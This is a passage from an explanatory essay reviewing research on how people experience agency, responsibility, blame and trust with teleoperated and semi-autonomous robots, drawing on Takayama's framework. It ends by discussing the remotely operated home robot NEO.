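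A second index measured whether people thought they or the robot had been responsible and in control, with higher scores meaning the robot. The humanoid scored 3.96 and the car 2.14. People gave the humanoid more responsibility, although a person was operating both robots. This fits Takayama's map well, because the robot that looked more like somebody else also seemed less like part of the operator.

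Some of the printed statistics contradict each other. For example, the paper reports F(1,52) = 1.66 with p below .08, but that F corresponds to a p of about .20. The pattern of averages is more trustworthy than the significance levels. Groom calls both effects significant in her doctoral dissertation, *Self extension into robots* (2010), but she is reporting the same experiment, not an independent replication.

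The measure itself is also open to doubt, because two friends can have similar personalities without either being part of the other. In addition, participants preferred the car's personality to the humanoid's, and their own robot's personality to that of a stranger's robot. Most people describe themselves favourably, so anything that makes a robot more likeable will bring its ratings closer to the ones people give themselves. The experiment may therefore have measured how much participants liked the robots.

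Suggestion is another possible explanation, since the two building conditions differed in what people believed about the robot. *Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) warns that researchers still rely on questionnaires after use to assess embodiment (the sense that a device is one's own body), and that expectation and suggestion can influence the answers.

### When the robot does some of the work

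Collision avoidance stops a telepresence robot from hitting walls and doors, but Takayama points out that it also takes control away from the pilot. Anti-lock brakes and power steering are automatic too, yet drivers stop noticing them, and she doesn't explain why collision avoidance is different.

Coyle and colleagues varied how much a computer assisted people with a task. A little assistance supported people's sense of agency, but heavy assistance lowered it even when it helped them reach their goals, according to the summary in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026).

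Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found a similar cost with a robotic arm. They had 24 people use a joystick to guide the arm towards objects such as a small can of tomato paste. Software blended each person's command with the robot's own:

*output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command*

When α was 0, the person steered the arm alone. When α was 1, the arm headed straight for the object whichever way the person pushed. The person still decided whether the arm moved and how fast, except close to the object, so the software mostly changed the arm's direction. As α rose, people performed better but reported a weaker sense of agency.

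Collier and colleagues explain this with the comparator model, a theory from cognitive science. People compare the result they expected from an action with the result they get, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. The researchers therefore propose tracking the angle between the direction a person commands and the direction the arm takes. If someone is steering straight at the can, that angle is zero however high α is set.

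The comparator model can also explain Takayama's contrast. A pilot who pushes forward and stops short of a doorway doesn't get the result they wanted. Power steering turns the wheels in the direction the driver is already steering. Anti-lock brakes likewise help a driver who is trying to stop, although drivers notice them when the pedal judders in an emergency. On this account, the sense of agency depends on how far the result departs from what the person intended, rather than on how much the machine does. Collier and colleagues also cite studies in which more automation increased people's sense of agency, which would fit this account.

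However, people may value control for its own sake. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot under both manual control and full autonomy. Full autonomy took much less effort, but by the end participants were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

The user's sense of agency also depends on whose intentions the robot carries out. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to rate their sense of agency with each on a five-point scale. Compared with a robot that the user drives, they estimated that ratings were 0.865 points lower when the robot acted autonomously, 1.996 points lower when a third party was involved, and 1.881 points lower when both were true.

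| Robot | Acts autonomously | Third party involved | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User drives it | No | No | 0 |
| User teaches it by demonstration | Yes | No | −0.87 |
| Hired professional drives it remotely | No | Yes | −2.00 |
| Manufacturer's program runs it | Yes | Yes | −1.88 |

A robot under a stranger's control was about as bad for the user's sense of agency as a fully autonomous one. An autonomous robot that the user had taught was much better than either. Yang and colleagues credit this to the user's control over the program, but their description of that robot also included the option to take over with a controller if dissatisfied. That option may explain the higher ratings. The ratings are also reflective judgements about imagined robots, mostly by young women, and people might feel differently while using one.

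### More autonomy, more self-extension

Groom's second experiment seems to contradict the research on assistance. She compared autonomous robots with teleoperated ones, which a person controls from a distance. She also varied whether people saw the robot directly or through a medium, and whether it was real or artificial. The 96 participants extended themselves further into autonomous robots than into teleoperated ones, and further into real robots than into artificial ones. Seeing the robot through a medium had little direct effect.

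Some of the conflict may come from what "autonomous" means. According to Stanford CIS (2010), the university's Center for Internet and Society, Groom's research compared people who teleoperated a robot with people who instructed it verbally. If her autonomous robots were the ones that followed spoken instructions, they still pursued the operator's goals, like the household robot that the user had taught. Giving instructions also spares the operator the steering that Lee and Takayama's pilots found burdensome. But people also evaluated the autonomous robots more positively, so liking could again account for the result.

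The other possibility is that self-extension and sense of agency are different, and that autonomy can raise one while lowering the other. *MESSPa* (2026) offers evidence that one can change without the other. The researchers built a shoulder pad that lets people feel the position of a robotic arm detached from their body. The pad increased people's sense of agency and helped them finish faster, but did not significantly change their sense that the arm belonged to them. The researchers suggest that ownership may take longer than one short session to develop.

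*Breathe with Me* (2025) proposes that a robot's help might strengthen the user's sense of agency, instead of weakening it, if the robot's actions feel like the user's own. The researchers found signs that synchronising a robot with signals from the user's body can increase this feeling of ownership, but their idea about assistance remains a suggestion.

Didion and colleagues examined what happens when people give a computer an instruction and leave the action to it. In the second of two online experiments, they analysed data from 47 people playing a simple game. Each time, the player either chose a direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to have the computer choose at random. A computer voice then said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved that way to win or lose points.

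To measure the immediate feeling of agency, the researchers used intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Players underestimated the gap between their key press and the computer's voice, but not the gap between the voice and the character's movement. Choosing the direction had no detectable effect on these estimates, but it greatly affected what players said afterwards. They mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it when the computer had chosen.

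This comes close to the kind of evidence needed to support Takayama's distinction, because a change in the task altered people's reflective judgement without detectably altering their immediate feeling. However, it concerns their own agency, not the computer's. The timing measure also has a problem, because the second gap began with the computer's voice and so contained no action by the player. Asking players to estimate the whole time from key press to movement would better test whether they felt the movement was theirs.

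### One line or several

Takayama places robots on a single line, where a robot that seems more like part of its operator must seem less like an agent of its own. *I Am My Robot* casts doubt on that, since a team needs at least two members and people felt more like a team with the robot they had extended themselves into.

Bowman and Banks, in *The [Object, Me, Symbiote, Other] in the Machine* (2024), apply to robots four categories from research on video games, where a player may treat their character as an Object, as Me, as a Symbiote whose identity blends or alternates with their own, or as a separate social Other. They order these from least to most social, so Object is at one end, next to Me, whereas Takayama puts the tool in the middle. They also suggest that emphasising control may lead operators to treat a robot as an Object, like a puppet, rather than as Me, but for Takayama a sense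 of control helps a tool become part of the user.

Banks, Harper and Bowman, in *Initial Validation of the Teleoperator-Avatar Robot Interaction Scale (TARX)* (2026), tested the categories with 141 people operating a robotic arm that copied their hand movements. Participants used it to sort coloured balls, sign their names and shake hands with a researcher. Afterwards, 59 called the arm an Object, 17 Me, 37 a Symbiote and 29 an Other. (These add up to 142, so one of the counts must be wrong.) The sense of control was fairly high in all four groups, from 4.84 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and no two groups differed significantly, so neither prediction about control gets much support.

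Takayama could reply that people chose a category after they had finished sorting balls, and that someone who had forgotten about the arm during the task might well call it an object afterwards. Some participants also complained of lag, so the arm didn't fully meet her conditions. It is harder for her to explain why people who felt emotionally closer to the robot reported more overlap between it and themselves, as did people who felt more in control. Closeness is a relationship with something else, so on a single line it should go with less overlap. One participant felt that the arm was "a part of me in a way" and also sympathised with it "like a friend".

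In *Shift and Blend*, Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues (2020) replace the line with two dimensions: how far something seems to have its own intentions, and how far it serves someone else's. Something low on both is a thing. A tool serves the user's intentions, an agent has its own, and a partner does both. They interviewed six visually impaired people and a trainer about guide dogs. One person described his dog as an extra sensory organ. Another's dog knew a garden where it could find bread and wouldn't come back until it had eaten it. A dog may also serve its owner by disobeying, as when it refuses to cross a dangerous road.

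They also had 16 master's students try BagSight, a backpack that pulls on its straps to steer the wearer away from obstacles and towards light. Blindfolded students compared it to having eyes, and one said that it "wanted to go to the fireworks", a recorded sound that marked a pretend party. These interviews show that people describe the same dog or backpack both as a tool and as a partner, but not that they experience it as both at once. Rozendaal and colleagues also allow for shifts between the two, such as unification, in which a partner becomes so well attuned to its user that it turns back into a tool. However, their scheme doesn't distinguish a hammer that someone merely finds useful from one that feels like part of the hand.

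Takayama's map can account for much of this. A robot that changes from partner to tool moves across the map, and a robot that seems like Dallas to his colleagues but like a vehicle to Dallas has a different position for each of them. If people claim a result on reflection that didn't feel like theirs at the time, the map's two axes at least allow for the disagreement. But the map can't show both sides of a guide dog's role at once, or distinguish feeling in control of a robotic arm from feeling that the arm is one's own.

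Researchers could fix this by asking separately how far a robot seems to have goals of its own, how far it seems part of the user and how much control the user feels, both during use and afterwards. Even Takayama's study of invisible tools included horse riders, whose horses have wishes of their own. Six ratings instead of two would be clumsy for a designer looking for ideas, but they would help explain how people experience a robot.

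## Who is held responsible, and who is trusted

Takayama's 2012 chapter discusses responsibility in two short passages. In one, she compares agentic objects to ambassadors and argues that these objects inherit the authority and responsibility of the people and institutions they represent. A cash machine has its bank's authority to pay out money, and a ticket machine in a car park has the operating company's authority to charge for parking.

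"Inherit" is slightly misleading, because an heir takes over what somebody else no longer holds, while the bank remains responsible. If the machine debits an account without paying out any notes, the bank still owes the customer the money. The cash machine is also an easy case, since only one institution is responsible for it and customers know which. Responsibility for a telepresence robot could lie with the pilot, an employer or the company that wrote the collision-avoidance software, and the chapter doesn't explain whose responsibility the robot inherits.

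In the other passage, Takayama writes that the makers of the da Vinci surgical robot had to leave out autonomous behaviour for legal reasons and to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Surgeons take responsibility for their actions, so the robot's movements must follow directly from theirs. This reasoning departs from the rest of the chapter, which focuses on perceived agency. Suppose a robot chose some of the cuts itself, but so smoothly that the surgeon felt she had made them. It would have the same position on Takayama's map as a robot that only copied her hands, but her responsibility for a bad cut would be very different.

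Takayama's lecture *embodied interactions with robotic agents* (2017) lists responsibility, credibility and earning trust as issues for future work. She places them under source orientation, meaning whom or what a person takes to be the source of a message or action. When a cash machine rejects a card, the customer might be annoyed with the machine, whoever programmed it, or the bank. With a telepresence robot, the possible sources include a person shown live on the screen.

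### One robot, five metaphors

Takayama and Go had already studied this confusion in *Mixing Metaphors in Mobile Remote Presence* (2012), a field study that Takayama presents in the same lecture. They interviewed and observed people at four companies that used telepresence robots, three of them in eight-week trials. The pilots included executives, engineers and a system administrator, and worked from 15 to more than 8,000 miles away. They found that people treated the robots in five ways.

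| Treated as | Example |
|---|---|
| A medium | Someone called it "Skype on wheels" |
| A robot | "Anything else? Anybody? Robot?" |
| An object | Someone complained that it was big and loud and banged into doors |
| A person | A local heard a scratchy speaker but didn't like to stop the pilot and adjust the knobs |
| A person with disabilities | Locals pushed it to its charger and emailed the pilot photographs of the whiteboard |

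Trouble arose when two people used different metaphors for the robot. One local, who treated it as a communication medium, hit its stop button at the end of a conversation, as if hanging up a phone. The pilot had been using the robot as a body and felt incapacitated.

Pilots also felt embarrassed by network failures they had not caused. One said that losing the wireless connection was embarrassing "because you end up being dead". People can be embarrassed without feeling responsible, as when they trip on a loose paving stone. But the pilots' embarrassment suggests that they expected colleagues to see the failure as something that had happened to the pilots themselves, or even as something they had done.

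Lee and Takayama asked who is at fault when a semi-autonomous robot damages something, such as furniture. Takayama and Go return to that question and add the case of a robot that blocks a hallway. Source orientation makes these questions awkward. If the navigation software stops the robot in a doorway, the people stuck behind it see the pilot's face on the screen and nothing that represents the software.

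They advise designers to help pilots and locals share a metaphor, avoid taking humanlike metaphors too far, and keep attention on the remote person. One pilot considered it a success when the robot became invisible and "it's just about the people there". This may be good advice for meetings, but the less locals notice the robot, the more easily they will blame the pilot for its faults. A plain message on the screen that the connection has dropped would spare the pilot some of that blame.

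*Mixing Metaphors* is an exploratory study of four workplaces. It shows that people use all five metaphors, but it can't show how common each one is or whether treating the robot as a person causes people to blame its pilot.

### Feeling responsible

Who feels responsible for a failure, whom others blame and who ought to answer for it are separate questions. A pilot whose connection drops may feel ashamed even though no colleague blames her and the company's network is at fault.

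The ghost game that Didion and colleagues ran is relevant to the feeling of agency. They based its design on an experiment by Pfister and colleagues, in which one person's key press prompted a second person to press another key. The first person showed intentional binding, the timing effect that marks a feeling of agency, for the second person's action, but neither person showed it for the final result.

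Didion and colleagues replaced the second person with a computer. In their first experiment, before the ghost game, a key press caused a beep, then a computer voice named a direction and a square moved that way. The 35 people whose data they analysed underestimated the time between the key press and the beep but overestimated the time between the voice and the movement, which is the opposite of binding.

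Didion and colleagues conclude from this and the ghost game that people don't feel agency over the final outcome, but judge that they caused it when the outcome is meaningful and their instruction is specific. They tested only the effect of specific instructions, since every round of the game had points at stake and they didn't ask people for a judgement in the first experiment, with its meaningless square. They also asked about causation, and a person can cause something without being responsible for it.

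The researchers advise designers to add friction, meaning steps that make people stop and consider their responsibility before a computer acts for them. That is sensible if immediate feelings are as unreliable as the timing data suggest. They caution that the results may not apply to more serious tasks such as remote surgery. The study also did not test Takayama's framework, because nobody measured how much the computer seemed like an agent.

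### Whom others blame

People do blame robots. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which the humanoid robot Robovie miscounted participants' scores in a scavenger hunt and withheld a $20 prize. Most participants argued with it, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame.

Researchers have studied how a robot's autonomy affects blame since at least Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006). Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, isolated the effect of describing a machine as autonomous. They gave 145 people short accounts of accidents, such as one in which a metal rod impaled a car plant worker's shoulder. Some accounts attributed the accident to an "autonomous robot" and others to a "machine", but they were otherwise identical. On seven-point scales, people rated the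 robot 0.27 points higher than the machine on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. A second study with 143 people found similar differences, but none in how much people thought the robot or machine could feel.

This supports Takayama's claim that people act on perceived agency, since two words changed the agency people saw and the blame they assigned. But the support is limited because the effects are small and one of the three questions in the blame score was whether the robot had *caused* the accident. Participants also read about robots rather than interacting with them, so the experiment concerns the reflective perspective.

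Readers blamed the manager in charge of safety about equally in both versions of these stories, even though they blamed the robot more in one. In a third study, where a military robot had killed a civilian, people blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a simpler one, but again they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation no less.

Other experiments did find a trade-off. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously and contributed to some harm. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and in the third study more blame for one meant less for the other. The results probably differ because a safety manager has a separate duty however clever the robot is, whereas blaming one driver for a collision gives people less reason to blame the other. *Human Attribution of Causality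 to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) similarly found that when a human and a moderately autonomous AI system swapped roles in a hacking scenario, people put more blame on whichever had done the hacking.

Earlier results are less consistent. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites one study in which people held partners with less perceived agency more responsible. It contrasts this with work by Furlough and colleagues, whose participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as environmental factors, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. The results may differ because "agency" covers both being in charge and being competent. If a robot seems able to plan, people may blame it more for a bad plan but also think it less likely to have made a mistake.

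Designers can also shift blame between characters within a single robot. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), researchers presented one robot either as a single character, Ping, or as two characters, Ping and Pong, with 12 people in each condition. When Ping and Pong controlled separate parts of the body, 8 of the 12 people blamed Pong for a mistake in a sorting task. When the two shared control, 8 of 12 blamed both. A second task produced no significant difference, so the effect may be fragile. Still, source orientation evidently depends partly on how designers introduce the robot, and a company might prefer its customers to blame a character like Pong.

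In NC State's account of the study by Furlough and colleagues, Gillan, one of the researchers, worries that employers may find it harder to hold human employees accountable if people blame autonomous robots for errors.

### Who ought to answer

The opposite danger is that a human takes the blame for the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone" when a nearby human absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. This protects the system and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A pilot whose colleagues blame them for a software fault is in a mild version of this position.

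Elish's idea explains what was right about leaving autonomy out of the da Vinci. If the robot only does what the surgeon's hands do, holding her responsible is fair. Adding autonomy while leaving her formally in charge would put her in the crumple zone, where she would be held responsible for more than she controlled. It could also make her feel less responsible, because heavy assistance lowers people's sense of agency.

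Telling people that a machine can't be at fault does not ensure that they blame the right human. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI. In one story, fraudsters cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to fake a kidnapping, and her husband paid without checking. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user of the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. Of the jurors, 36% gave the system some of the fault. The researchers then explained that the system is not a legal person and had the jurors divide the fault again without it.

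Much of the system's share went to the user or the victim, which Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. The range is wide because leakage is hard to define. For example, a juror might begin by assigning 10% to the victim, 30% to the user, 40% to the company and 20% to the system. If the system's share is divided among the humans in the same proportions, the victim gets 12.5%, the user 37.5% and the company 50%, so the victim's share grows even though the juror's view of the humans hasn't changed.

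Even small shifts in blame can be expensive. A victim who is 1% at fault for a loss of $100,000 recovers $99,000 under a rule that deducts their share, but nothing under the American doctrine of contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who is even slightly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover all the damages due to them from any party that deployed or used generative AI carelessly. This would help more when blame shifts to a user who can't pay than when it shifts to the victim, whose own share would still be deducted.

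These stories were about chatbots and similar software, so robots may produce a different pattern. Either way, the general lesson for Takayama's framework is that a machine's perceived agency helps predict where people will place blame, but deciding who should be held responsible requires finding out who could have prevented the harm.

### Trusting the robot, or the person behind it

Trust divides similarly between the person and the robot. A colleague may trust Dallas to repay a loan and still step back when Dallasbot comes round the corner. Rae, Takayama and Mutlu (2013), in *In-body Experiences*, studied trust between people who met through a machine, not trust in the machine itself.

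They recruited 29 pairs of strangers about 2,000 miles apart. The local partner gave the remote partner a 15-minute tour of a mock museum. Some pairs used a tablet that the local partner carried, some used a telepresence robot that the local partner steered, and others used the same robot, but the remote partner steered it.

Before and after the tour, the pairs played a game in which each player received 30 tokens a round. Tokens a player kept doubled in value. Tokens put in a shared pool tripled, and the players split them equally. If both pooled everything, each got 90, and if both kept everything, each got 60. If one kept everything while the other pooled everything, the one who kept got 105 and the other got 45. After every five rounds, the player with the higher total won a bonus of 300, or both did if they tied. Rae and colleagues measured the trust gained by the change in a person's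 earnings after the tour.

| System | Who controlled it | Average change in tokens | Local partner | Remote partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Local | +2.9 | +55.8 | −50.0 |
| Robot | Local | +37.6 | +20.3 | +54.9 |
| Robot | Remote | −23.7 | +78.5 | −125.9 |

When the local was in control, average earnings rose more with the robot than with the tablet. With the robot, they rose more when the local drove than when the remote partner did. Both differences were statistically significant, but the second surprised the researchers, who had expected remote control to help. They noticed that with the robot, each partner gained more when the *other* person was driving. Their explanation is that people are vulnerable when someone else drives them around or drives a robot in the room with them, and this gives the driver a chance to prove dependable.

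The explanation is plausible, but a player's own earnings are a poor measure of that player's trust. People earn more when their partner pools, and most when they exploit a partner who pools. The remote drivers may have lost 125.9 tokens because they pooled generously and their partners took advantage, which would make the drivers the trusting ones. The pair's average measures cooperation better because each pooled token adds one to their joint total, though the bonus for a tie distorts the average. None of the full questionnaire scales showed a significant effect. On one question, people were more confident that their partner would repay a loan when the local had control (5.20 versus 4.50 out of seven), but with so many questions, a few such differences will appear by chance.

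### A home robot with a remote driver

NEO, a humanoid robot for housework, raises all these problems. Its maker, the California company 1X, opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000. DroneXL (2025) reported that when the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a remote operator had to carry out every task. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the Chinese maker Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will require remote control.

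The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can use an app to decide when an operator may take over the robot and for which tasks. They can also have people blurred in the operator's view and put parts of the home off limits.

The following application of Takayama's framework to NEO is conjecture. In the moment, NEO may well seem like an agent to an owner watching it fold a towel, whoever is controlling it. On reflection, an owner who has booked an operator knows that a person is folding the towel, but a guest who walks in during the session doesn't. NEO's advertising encourages the impression that the robot acts by itself. In the launch video, quoted in The Express Tribune's *£15k humanoid robot cleaner Neo sparks privacy fears with 'expert mode' feature*, the owner sets the chores and "Neo does the rest". Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten promotional videos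 from robot makers and found that five didn't state whether the robot was acting by itself.

The operator's experience should be closer to that of a telepresence pilot. If NEO responds promptly, the operator may stop noticing the robot and feel that a broken glass is their own clumsiness. But the operator works through a network connection, with hands somebody else designed and a view the owner has partly blurred. An operator who makes NEO bump into a person hidden by the privacy filter could well end up in the moral crumple zone, blamed for an accident they had little control over.

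Staff at 1X are in the best position to know who or what was in control when the glass broke. The owner has to rely on them, which is a reason to fit the robot with a visible signal and keep records that owners can inspect. The Robot Report likewise argues that 1X would need to be open about when a person is in control. In most cases 1X also seems to be the right party to answer for the damage, since it sells the robot, arranges for the operators and sets the limits they work under. Here the cash machine is a good model after all, because a customer can complain to the bank without knowing whether software or a clerk made the mistake.

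Trust is harder to hand over to the company in this way, because the owner has to decide what to leave NEO alone with. If Rae and colleagues are right, an operator who handles the crockery carefully will earn the owner's trust. But an owner who thinks the robot did the work will trust the robot instead, and may leave it with the best glasses after the operator has logged off. An owner who knows about the operator won't make that mistake, but has to worry about privacy, because an operator who is careful with glasses may still read the letters on the table. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers must agree to let employees see into their homes through the robot's cameras.
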